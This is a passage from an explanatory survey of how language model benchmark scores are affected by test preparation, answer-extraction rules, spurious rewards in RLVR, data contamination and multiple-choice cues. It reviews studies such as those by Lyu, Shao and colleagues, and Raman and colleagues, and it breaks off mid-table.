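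MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four, so the models had practised answering A to D but not E to J. When the researchers randomly removed six wrong options from each question, equal preparation cut the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining gap was no longer significant. Part of the lead on MMLU-Pro therefore came from the unfamiliar number of options. Newer models may also be slightly better at hard questions.

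### Instruction-tuned and chat models

The experiments above compare base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the main experiment on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, including Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, and got similar results. Identical fine-tuning removed nearly the whole gap on MMLU and most of it on GSM8K (last rows of the table above).

The researchers suggest that developers' aims changed. In early and mid-2023, developers trained chat models mainly to give replies that people preferred, and Meta's report on Llama 2 contains no benchmark results for the chat versions. They later also designed post-training to raise benchmark scores. If the researchers are right, a recent assistant may outscore its base model because its developers added exam practice to the alignment training, rather than because training on human preferences helps with exams.

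This experiment compares newer assistants with older ones, so it doesn't measure an alignment tax or bonus. To measure one, researchers need to give the same preparation to a base model and the assistant built from it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this for many pairs in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, although they were mainly interested in rankings. They tested 61 base and instruction-tuned models on 24 benchmarks, first directly and then after fine-tuning each model on each benchmark's training questions. The prompts contained no solved examples.

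One of the benchmarks, NQ-Open, consists of factual questions without answer options. The table compares the five highest-ranked base models on this test with their instruction-tuned versions. The ranks are approximate because Zhang and colleagues reordered models whose scores were too close to separate statistically.

| Model | Rank before: base | Rank before: instruction-tuned | Rank after: base | Rank after: instruction-tuned |
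|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 24 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 15 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemma-7B | 4 | 20 | 8 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 25 | 13 | 22 |

Without preparation, the instruction-tuned versions ranked 12 to 22 places below their base models. After the same practice, two of them ranked directly behind their base models. Those two had probably kept most of their factual knowledge but answered in a style that scored poorly, as may have happened with Anthropic's models on TriviaQA. Their ranks without preparation therefore probably overstate the alignment tax on their knowledge. Practice on NQ-Open's training questions could have taught them some facts, but the base models received the same practice.

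The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-7B, however, remained 16 places behind. It may really have lost some ability to recall facts, or the fine-tuning may not have been enough to undo its habits, since Zhang and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights to save memory. Ranks are also a poor measure of the size of a difference, because many models may have nearly equal scores.

### Rankings after equal preparation

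Equal preparation also made the benchmarks rank models more similarly. Zhang and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of pairs on average, up from 76%. NQ-Open's average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

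Models' scores on different tests agreed more closely after equal preparation. A single factor, a weighted combination of all the scores, accounted for 70% of the variation between models before preparation and 86% afterwards. This is a sign that the preparation removed something specific to each test, just as gains on one test that did not appear on another were a sign of score inflation in the audits of American schools.

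That factor may be how well the models learn, rather than what they already know. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, a 2026 blog post, Zhang writes that preparation changes the question from which model was ready for the test to which one "learns this best". A model that learns quickly from examples would then do well on all 24 tests, even if it started with less knowledge. Zhang therefore recommends direct testing for people who will use a model as it is, and equal preparation for those who plan to train it further.

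Zhang and colleagues have evidence that fine-tuning doesn't create the ranking. They ranked the base models by how well each predicted ordinary text before any preparation, and this ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after preparation (τ = 0.78). The agreement was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text while raising its benchmark scores, so text prediction is a poor guide to what an assistant can do.

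The researchers' choice of benchmarks may have favoured the method somewhat. They left out five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, did not improve on them after fine-tuning. They also excluded one whose direct rankings ran opposite to those of nearly all the others. However, this second exclusion made the benchmarks agree more before preparation, which left less room for the method to improve agreement.

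If evaluators always gave models the same fine-tuning before testing them, developers would have less reason to train for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models a leaderboard as a game in which each developer can put resources into raising its score. It proves that ordinary leaderboards generally have no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by training slightly more to overtake a rival. With enough shared preparation, further practice adds so little that no developer finds it worthwhile, and the ranking follows the models' underlying quality.

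The proof assumes that practice brings diminishing returns. In a case study of Qwen2.5 models, Chen and colleagues estimated that after 3,000 steps of shared fine-tuning, a developer would need at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. The estimate also supports Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' assumption that practice eventually stops helping, at least on the benchmark in the case study.

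### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

Even when every model gets the same preparation, the choice of material affects the result. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points across the datasets. If the examples taught only format, the choice of dataset should have mattered much less.

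They therefore developed a method that needs almost no training data. In the first stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for answering a single solved example correctly, which teaches it what an answer should look like. In the second, the model practises on the benchmark's own questions without the answer key. It answers each question 32 times, and the software rewards the replies that match the most common answer.

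Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics base model, and to versions that other teams had trained further on mathematics, using either RLVR or worked solutions. The results are evidence about reasoning training, not about training on human preferences. The trained versions had led the base model by 27 points on average. After the new preparation, the gap almost vanished, and the base model overtook several of them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on solutions from a much stronger model, kept its lead, so the method doesn't make all models equal.

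The change was even larger for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Its base version rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500, while a version trained with reinforcement learning fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. The gap shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. The original 0.6% was a very poor measure of the base model's mathematical ability.

The scores before preparation came from other teams' papers, but Wang and Heckel measured the scores after preparation themselves, using their own prompt and a limit of about 3,000 tokens per reply. Those conditions may have caused the trained Llama model's drop of almost four points and some of the narrowing between models.

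The models practised on the test questions but never saw the correct answers. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The models scored almost as well on that half as on the questions they had practised.

A more serious problem is that rewarding the most common answer can make a model more consistent as well as teach it the format. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and scatters the rest over many different wrong answers. Its average score on that problem is 40%, but its most common answer is right. Training it to give that answer consistently could raise its score to nearly 100%, even if every reply had been legible from the start. On MATH500, this stage alone helped a smaller Qwen model more than the single solved example did, which suggests that consistency accounted for much of the improvement.

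RLVR may raise scores in the same way, by making a model reliably give a correct answer that it previously gave only sometimes. In that case, Wang and Heckel gave the base model much the same treatment as the models they compared it with, so it is not surprising that it caught up. Their result is good evidence that the base model could already reach many of the right answers. It is weaker evidence that the original gains were "artifacts of task familiarity", as they describe them, because a more reliable model is more useful to someone who asks a question only once.

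Rewarding a model for agreement between its replies can also reinforce a wrong answer. On a test of diagnosing patients from hospital records, Wang and Heckel skipped the solved example and trained a small Qwen model only to agree with itself. It learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases, and its accuracy was 25%. Models given both the solved example and the agreement training improved substantially, including some that were already instruction-tuned. MedGemma-3-4B-it, a medical assistant model from Google, rose from 69.4% to 86%, so even a model trained as an assistant can score well below its ability on an unfamiliar test.

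## Studies that score the same answers twice or vary the prompt

Running a second answer extractor over the same replies is a lighter check than fine-tuning every model before a test, because it doesn't change the models. If both extractors work properly, any part of a gain that appears with only one of them did not come from better answers. Lyu applied this check in October 2026 to models trained by RLVR, not RLHF.

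### One set of replies, two gains

Lyu tested seven released pairs of models on up to 500 questions from each of several benchmarks, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. Each pair consists of a base model and a version trained from it by RLVR, with no instruction tuning in between. Lyu scored the replies twice, first with extractors copied from public code and then with a single *fixed extractor* written for the study. The fixed extractor accepts a letter in an answer box, after words such as "the answer is", or alone on a line. If it finds no stated answer, it marks the reply wrong.

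Each extractor gives a gain, which is the trained model's accuracy minus the base model's. Lyu defines three quantities:

reported gain = the gain under a public extractor

format gain = reported gain − gain under the fixed extractor

format share = format gain / reported gain

On ARC-Challenge, RLVR raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 30.6 points when an extractor that reads only boxed answers scored the replies, and by 9.8 points when the fixed extractor scored the same replies. The format gain is therefore 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, and the format share is 20.8/30.6, or 68%.

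Even the remaining 9.8-point gain is probably too large. The fixed extractor failed to find an answer in 56 of the base model's 500 replies, but in only seven of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, a public extractor with looser rules found the right answer, usually because the base model had written out the whole option on its own line. With that extractor, the gain was 1.0 point. Language models that read the replies to 80 of the questions judged both models right 90% of the time. Nearly all of the 30.6-point gain may therefore have come from format.

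### The pooled result and its limits

Four of the seven pairs showed a clear multiple-choice gain that the fixed extractor could detect. All four have about 7 billion parameters and come from the SimpleRL family. Lyu pooled 46 comparisons, each combining a pair, a benchmark, a prompt and a public extractor. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor.

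| What Lyu measured | Format share |
|---|---|
| Four 7B pairs, fixed extractor | 82% |
| The same pairs, with language models reading the replies | 77% |
| Only the gains reported by an extractor that also reads letters outside boxes | 56% |
| One 32B pair, fixed extractor | 2% |

The cause is a change in where the models write their answers. Where the fixed extractor found an answer, 27% of the base models' replies contained a box, compared with 58% of the trained models'. The base models mostly stated their answers in a sentence, which an extractor that reads only boxes misses. On mathematics problems, both kinds of model boxed almost every answer, and the format gain under such an extractor was close to zero. The format share was only slightly lower when the prompt asked for a box (79%) than when it did not (86%).

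Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules could have produced the result. To check this, two language models read 2,720 of the replies without being shown the right answer or which model had written the reply, and a third decided the cases where their readings differed. Where the extractor had found a letter, the readings matched it 98.6% of the time. The readings also found answers in about a tenth of the replies where the extractor had found none, and those answers were right more often for the trained models. This is why the estimate from the readings is 77%, though the sample is too small to distinguish it from 82%. No person has checked the readings.

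The measured gain depends heavily on which public extractor is used. When different extractors scored the same replies, the largest and smallest gains differed by a median of 15 points. An extractor from OpenAI's simple-evals program looks for a line beginning "Answer:", but Lyu did not prompt the models to write one. That extractor gave the trained model a score of zero in 14 of 25 comparisons.

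The 32B pair is the main evidence against generalising. Its base model boxed 99% of its answers when asked to, and its trained version boxed only 15% when not asked, so RLVR had added few boxed answers. Before generating these replies, Lyu had said that a share below 40% would limit the main finding to models of 7B and smaller. But this pair also came from a different laboratory and was trained with a different method, so size may not explain the result.

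Lyu also warns against applying the 82% to published gains, because the study used its own prompts and paired some extractors with benchmarks they weren't designed for. SimpleRL-Zoo reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU after training. In Lyu's tests, the same base and trained models scored 24.0% and 55.8% with a box-only extractor, and 53.6% and 57.4% with the fixed one. The trained model's three scores fall within two points, while the base model's span almost 30, so most of the disagreement about how much RLVR added comes from differing estimates of the base model's ability.

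A low format share doesn't mean that the rest of a gain comes from knowledge or reasoning. In a pilot with another prompt, Lyu found a format share of only 31% for this pair on MMLU. The proportion of replies with a readable answer, *r* in the formula for accuracy, rose from 0.55 for the base model to 0.76 for the trained model, while the accuracy of those answers hardly changed, from 55.8% to 56.7%. Lyu's definition doesn't count a gain from stating an answer more often as format gain, although the trained model may have known no more than the base model.

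### When the model already knows the format

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained their own models, which let them control the answer format. They used GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and asked the models to put each final answer after four hash signs. A strict extractor accepted only the first answer written that way. A lenient one used the last number in the reply if no answer was written that way.

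| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6 | 85.4 | 19.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 91.6 | 13.9 | −0.2 |

The smaller Qwen model could already solve most of the problems but did not write hash signs. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised its strict score from 11.1% to 55.5% without any training. When Chang and colleagues instead asked for and rewarded boxed answers, which the model already gave, RLVR added only 6.9 points. SmolLM2 used neither format reliably at the start, and it gained about 30 points with either.

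Lyu found large format gains on multiple choice and almost none on mathematics, whereas Chang and colleagues found large gains on mathematics. The results differ because the gain depends on whether the starting model already writes its answers in the required place. The subject matters only because models format their answers differently in different subjects.

Because automatic extractors can misread replies, Chang and colleagues also had two people judge 625 replies. Based on their judgments, the smaller Qwen model's gain in correct answers was 2 to 5 points, depending on how unclear cases are counted. The 95% interval runs from −27 to +30, so the answers may not have improved at all, but even its upper end is less than half of the strict gain.

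RLVR can also make a model worse at following a request for a format other than the one used in training. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B put its answer after hash signs 95% of the time when asked. After training with boxed answers, this rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and rose slightly in the fifth. A test that accepted only answers after hash signs would have counted much of that drop as lost mathematical ability, although an extractor that accepts many formats showed almost no difference.

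### Rewarding the box alone

Researchers can also test the role of format by removing correctness from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
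| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Replies chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any reply containing an answer box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues found that rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box produced 47% of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Their other results suggest that format does not account for half of the usual gain. The base model wrote Python code in 65% of its replies, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Those replies were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with the box reward made the model use code much more often.

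Halfway through training, the model rewarded for boxes had reached 71.4%, above its final score. By then it had switched from ordinary language to code on 152 of the 500 questions, and its accuracy on them had risen from 23.7% to 78.3%, which accounts for about 83 of the 110 additional correct answers. When Shao and colleagues rewarded a box only in replies without Python, the gain disappeared. If the box reward had worked by making answers legible, excluding replies with Python should have made little difference. Most of the reward's effect therefore probably came from eliciting a method that the model already knew.

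The figure of one half also depends on when the gains are measured. At the halfway point, the box reward had added 22.0 points, about three quarters of the 28.8 points added by rewarding correct answers.

The gain from random rewards is harder to explain. Shao and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples several replies to a question, then makes those with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out. But GRPO also uses *clipping*, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.1, the upper limit is 0.12. For one at 0.9, it is 1.08, and no probability can exceed 1, so the upper limit never restrains tokens that are already likely. Random rewards can therefore strengthen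 a model's existing tendencies. When the researchers removed clipping, the model improved or got worse by chance.

Strengthening a habit helps only if the habit is good. Random and wrong rewards improved Llama and OLMo models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues state in the abstract of their 2026 revision that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models don't reflect real improvements in capability. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report that random rewards can improve performance when training is limited to a narrow set of problems that the model can already solve, but damage the model when the prompts are varied.

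### Chat templates and understated baselines

The starting score of 49.4% may have been too low. Assistants receive each message inside a *chat template*, a fixed pattern of markers that shows who is speaking. A base model may have had little or no training on one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official template substantially lowered the scores of two Qwen base models on MATH-500. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RLVR, much of its apparent gain only brought it back to the base model's score without the template.

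Other changes to the prompt have similar effects. Shao and colleagues made the same model begin every reply with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. They also report in a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that replacing the default prompt with an irrelevant one raised the model's score by about 19 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

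In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with scores from the model developers or from standardised evaluations. Most of the papers had reported much lower scores than these, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the base model did when properly tested. They attribute the differences to answer formats, extractors, length limits and sampling settings.

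Other teams have measured the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 64% on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues' box reward took the model to 63.2%, so it may have added nothing beyond what a better test of the base model would have shown. Random rewards took the model to 70.8%, and rewards for correct answers took it to 78.5%. Measured from 64%, those are gains of about 7 and 14 points instead of 21 and 29.

This calculation assumes that a better test would leave the trained model's score unchanged, but it might raise both models' scores. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that some of their comparisons are uneven, since they compare zero-shot scores after training with few-shot scores before it. They reply that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt. That is a reasonable standard for a training method, but it doesn't show how much a particular model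 learned. To find out, researchers would have to test both models in the same improved way. Wang and Heckel attempt this by giving both models the same preparation, which changes their weights. Chandak and colleagues ask developers to publish their models and the models' individual answers so that others can check the results.

### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues instead propose that random rewards succeeded because Qwen had seen the test questions in pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models completed it word for word.

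| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (% completed exactly) | Llama3.1-8B (% completed exactly) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, many of which lacked the information needed to solve them. This is strong evidence of *contamination*, the presence of test questions in the training data. It does not by itself show that contamination caused the gains, because a memorised answer should help the base model too. Contamination could explain the gains only if later training made the model better at retrieving what it had memorised.

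To test this, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen before. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly damaged it. They conclude that contamination explains the effect of random rewards on MATH-500. But long arithmetic expressions also differ from competition problems in other ways, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

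The two AIME exams are more closely comparable because both come from the same American mathematics competition. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 exam. On the 2025 exam, which appeared after the model's training, rewards other than those for correct answers changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. The pattern fits contamination, but each exam has only 30 questions, so 10 points is about three answers.

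Memorised answers cannot fully explain the model's skill. Shao and colleagues report that it stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which would make a memorised answer wrong. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story. It may have memorised how to handle certain kinds of question as well as some of the answers.

Later papers disagree about how much of the gains contamination explains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to shortcuts that retrieve memorised answers. But it counts questions that the model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to show. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical model in which random rewards can help even without contamination. An earlier version of that paper argues that its training data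 was clean because none of the datasets appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. That list may be incomplete, and clean training questions don't rule out leaked test questions.

### Gains beyond a format reward

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward for format with a reward for the model's own confidence, measured by how strongly it favoured particular next tokens. Training with the confidence reward used no correct answers. Across six instruction-tuned models and five benchmarks, the confidence reward beat the format reward in 25 of 30 cases, which should not happen if reinforcement learning only teaches format. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, went from 11.0% on AIME to 15.6% with the format reward and 27.0% with the confidence reward.

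GPQA, the set of hard science questions, was the only multiple-choice test. Averaged over the six models, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 29.1% with the format reward and to 31.9% with the confidence reward. The format reward alone produced two thirds of the total gain. One model started at 17.9%, well below chance, which suggests that many of its answers were missing or unreadable.

The remaining third is not clearly better reasoning. Except on GSM8K, the models were tested on the same questions they had trained on. Rewarding confidence, like rewarding agreement between replies, may mainly make a model more consistent. On GSM8K, where the test questions were new, the confidence reward beat the format reward by more than one point for only one of the six models, Mistral-7B, which scored 49.2% with the confidence reward and 39.3% with the format reward.

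*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a late pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B on synthetic math word problems. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a starting score of 2.5%, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. This rules out the idea that any reward would produce the gain. A large part of the gain could still come from learning the answer format, because correct rewards teach that too. A third group, rewarded only for putting the answer in a box, would have shown how much.

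Clay and colleagues provide evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model behaviour it almost never shows, not just strengthen existing habits. When they rewarded a model only for producing an exact target sentence, it learned nothing if it never wrote that sentence by chance. They found that partial credit for getting closer can overcome this, although producing a particular sentence is a much simpler task than an exam.

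Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, examine gains question by question with the answer format held constant. They call a question *realized* if the model answers it correctly in normal use, and *reachable* if a specified search finds the right answer within a fixed budget of attempts. When a question that was already reachable becomes realized after training, the model has become more reliable, while a question that becomes reachable for the first time is better evidence of a new ability. Li and colleagues found that reachability and realization don't always change together. Lyu reports that part of a gain remains when the prompt format is controlled.

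### What carries over to RLHF

None of these experiments measures the format gain from RLHF. Lyu accepted only models trained by RLVR directly from a base model and rejected candidates that had supervised training first, including a set of public RLHF checkpoints, so the 82% is not an estimate for alignment training.

The figure may differ when training relies on people comparing replies, because they have little reason to prefer a LaTeX box to a sentence, while RLVR directly rewards boxed answers if its program checks for them. Alignment training could also move answers to places an extractor doesn't search. This happened with RLVR in Lyu's small pilot on Llama-3.1-8B, where the fixed extractor showed a loss of 19 points. Among the replies it could parse, the trained model was right 75.5% of the time and the base model 73.8%, so an evaluator who saw only the total would have reported a large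 tax.

The supervised training that usually comes before RLHF can also change how a model writes its answers. Chang and colleagues trained a model on two versions of 7,377 worked solutions, which differed only in whether the final answer was marked with a box or with hash signs. Before training, the model scored 56 points higher with boxes than with hash signs. After training on the hash version, it scored 54 points higher with hash signs. Accuracy under the lenient extractor fell from 70% to about 55% after training on either version, so the model learned a new format while its answers got worse.

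The scoring method also limits the comparison. One widely used program uses letter scoring for MMLU by default. The model writes nothing under letter scoring, so Lyu's format gain cannot arise, although symbol binding still matters. When the model writes its answers, assistant training doesn't guarantee a fair starting point. The Qwen model that scored 11.1% on GSM8K before RLVR, for example, was already an instruction-tuned assistant.

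## Tests that change or remove the answer options

Even when a scoring program reads every answer correctly, the list of options can help a model pick an answer it could not have produced unaided. Suppose a question asks for the solution of 3x + 7 = 22 and offers 3, 4, 5 and 6. A model that can't rearrange the equation can try each number until one fits. If it miscalculates and gets 5.2, it can choose 5 because 5.2 isn't listed. On a history question, it might rule out two of four options and guess between the others. It may also use cues in the wording, such as one option being much more specific than the rest.

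Some of the help that answer options give requires knowledge. A model has to understand an equation to check a solution, and it usually has to know some history to reject a wrong date, but it can spot the most specific option without knowing the subject. A correct letter doesn't show which method the model used. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) reports that models may treat several options as partly correct, so their answer may only be the option they rate least wrong.

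### The same questions with and without options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much answer options help models. They tested 27 models, some of them reasoning models, on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MATH. Each model reasoned and answered once with the options and once without them. The researchers removed questions that make no sense without options, such as those beginning "Which of the following", and compared scores only on questions that a program could grade in both formats.

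Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options, and the gap was larger still for reasoning models. Part of any such gap comes from guessing, so Raman and colleagues subtract what guessing would add. Let A_MC be a model's accuracy with options, A_FT its accuracy without them, and k the number of options (not the share of items known, as in the earlier worked model). Their measure of *exploitation* is

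E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k.

A model that scores 80% with four options and 60% without them has

E = (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.10,

or 10 percentage points. If it had guessed blindly on the 40% it couldn't answer, it would have scored 70%, and E is the excess over that. A raw gap of 35 points, say from 55% to 90%, gives an E of about 24 points on four-option questions.

Reasoning models generally had higher values of E than the others, and the three highest values came from reasoning models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so those that also did well without options could not have a large gap between the two scores. OpenAI's o3, for example, answered 77.3% of questions without options. If it guessed blindly on the rest in a four-option test, it would score 83%, which leaves at most 17 points for E. These results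 therefore don't show that larger models make less use of options.

"Exploitation" is a harsh name for some of what E measures. In the example, a model would also reach 80% if it ruled out two wrong options on every question it couldn't answer and guessed between the remaining two, because 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80. E also rises when the grading program rejects a correct free answer because of how the model wrote it.

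Correcting a near miss explains only a minority of the gains in reasoning models. When these models were right with options but wrong without them, the option they picked was the one closest to the wrong answer they gave without them about 23% of the time. The figure was 86% for Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model.

In another version of the test, a model first worked out an answer without options, then saw the options and had to name a letter at once. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores were a good guide to free-answer performance if models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. Reasoning models usually can't take this test, because they start reasoning again when the options appear. The Qwen3 models can, because users can switch their reasoning off, and these models gained more from reasoning with the options in view than any non-reasoning model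 did. This was true even after the researchers subtracted what each model could score from the options alone.

### Options without a question

Researchers can hide the question to measure how well a model can pick the right answer from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models this way on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models beat random guessing, and GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the ARC questions correctly. Letting models reason first raised their scores in at least 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when they saw the question, but in only 15 when they didn't. Longer reasoning added little when the question was hidden.

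The researchers then read 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC and found that some relied on shallow cues. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle, and chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. This was correct, as the hidden question was which option would best demonstrate an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out, which was wrong.

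In their explanations, the models more often recalled facts about the options, rejected false statements or tried to work out the missing question. Shown several lists of cell parts, one model guessed that the question was about what all plant and animal cells contain, and ruled out the lists with chloroplasts or cell walls. When a model stated a guess at the question and chose the correct option, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%.

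These figures don't prove that inferring the question led to the right answer. A model might choose an option for some other reason and then invent a question to fit it. If that option is right, the invented question is more likely to resemble the real one. Models may also have seen some of the questions in training, although none of their guesses repeated a question word for word. The written explanations passed several checks. In one, GPT-5 identified the chosen option from the explanation more than 90% of the time. But Balepur and colleagues treat the explanations only as soft evidence of how the models chose.

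Reconstructing a question from its answers is test-taking skill, by the definition used here, if it earns points on questions the model could not otherwise answer. It takes real ability. The model in the cell example needed to know some biology, and students with partial knowledge reason in much the same way. But a biology test is meant to measure whether someone can answer the question they are given, and working out what the examiner probably had in mind is a different skill.

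In a normal test, a model probably earns fewer points from the options alone than its choices-only score suggests, because it can read the question and doesn't need to infer it. It must also be able to answer many of the same questions in the ordinary way, so GPT-5's choices-only score of 55.7% doesn't mean that more than half of its usual score comes from tricks. As Balepur and colleagues argue, a high choices-only score is not enough to show that a model or a benchmark is flawed.

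A model can pick up far more cues from the answer options through training than through prompting. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the right option from the answer options alone, then tested it on items it had not trained on. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. Before this training, it scored 23% on the same task on MMLU-Pro. The 18-point gain can't reflect better answers to the questions, because the model's input did not include them.

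MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU because its developers had GPT-4 Turbo write extra wrong answers. These may differ from the right answers in some regular way. Using prompting alone, Raman and colleagues found MMLU-Pro mostly harder to exploit than MMLU. Both results could be right if the machine-written options contain patterns that models can exploit only after practice.

### Taking away the right answer

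Elimination should fail when every listed answer is wrong. Raman and colleagues tested this by replacing one option in each question with a statement that no other option was correct. On four-option tests, the new option replaced the correct answer, and so became correct itself, a quarter of the time. Otherwise it replaced a wrong answer.

In choices-only tests, this change cut the reasoning models' lead over the others from 12.6 points to 5.3. Reasoning models picked the new option 56% of the time, compared with 30% for the others, and their explanations suggest that they often treated the question as a possible trick. Some of the drop therefore had little to do with lost cues.

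Models chose the new option less often when they could see the question. DeepSeek-R1-70B chose it in only 6% of the cases where it was wrong and in 58% of those where it was right. In the other 42%, the model picked a wrong answer, possibly because it settled for the least bad option or because it made a mistake in its working and found the resulting answer on the list. When reasoning models first answered freely and then chose from a list with the new option, their accuracy was 2 to 15 points lower than on ordinary multiple choice.

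### Scores that are too low

Multiple-choice scores can also understate a model's capability. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 instruction-tuned models the same MMLU questions with options labelled A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV, and told them to reply with only the label. Average accuracy was 42.2% with letters, 63.1% with numbers and 32.6% with Roman numerals. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 80.6% with numbers and 8.4% with Roman numerals, far below chance.

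Renaming option B as option II can change a model's score without changing what it knows about history. The scoring program accepted only exact matches, and many models didn't reply with the kind of label requested. On MMLU-Pro, 99% of replies were valid labels when the prompt asked for numbers, but only 51% were when it asked for letters. Many of the rejected replies were numbers. Adding three solved examples to the prompt brought no significant improvement. Lim and Lim ran compressed versions of the models, which may have followed instructions less well than the originals. A more lenient scoring program would have narrowed the differences.

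*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) kept the answer options but asked models to print the text of the correct one instead of its letter. Of 18 models, 17 scored lower. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 75% to 55%, while GPT-4o lost only four points. The scoring program here also accepted only exact matches.

Stricter instructions about the reply are only a partial solution. According to Molfese and colleagues, they make answers easier to extract but leave a model less freedom to reason before it answers.

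### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the answer options. In *answer matching*, a model is given only the question and replies in its own words. A second model is given the question, the reply and the correct answer, and checks whether the reply means the same as the correct answer. This is easier than judging a reply without the correct answer, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

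They first checked the method on hard problems from MATH, where a program can verify free-form answers. They measured the method's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

| How the researchers graded Qwen2.5-7B on MATH | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
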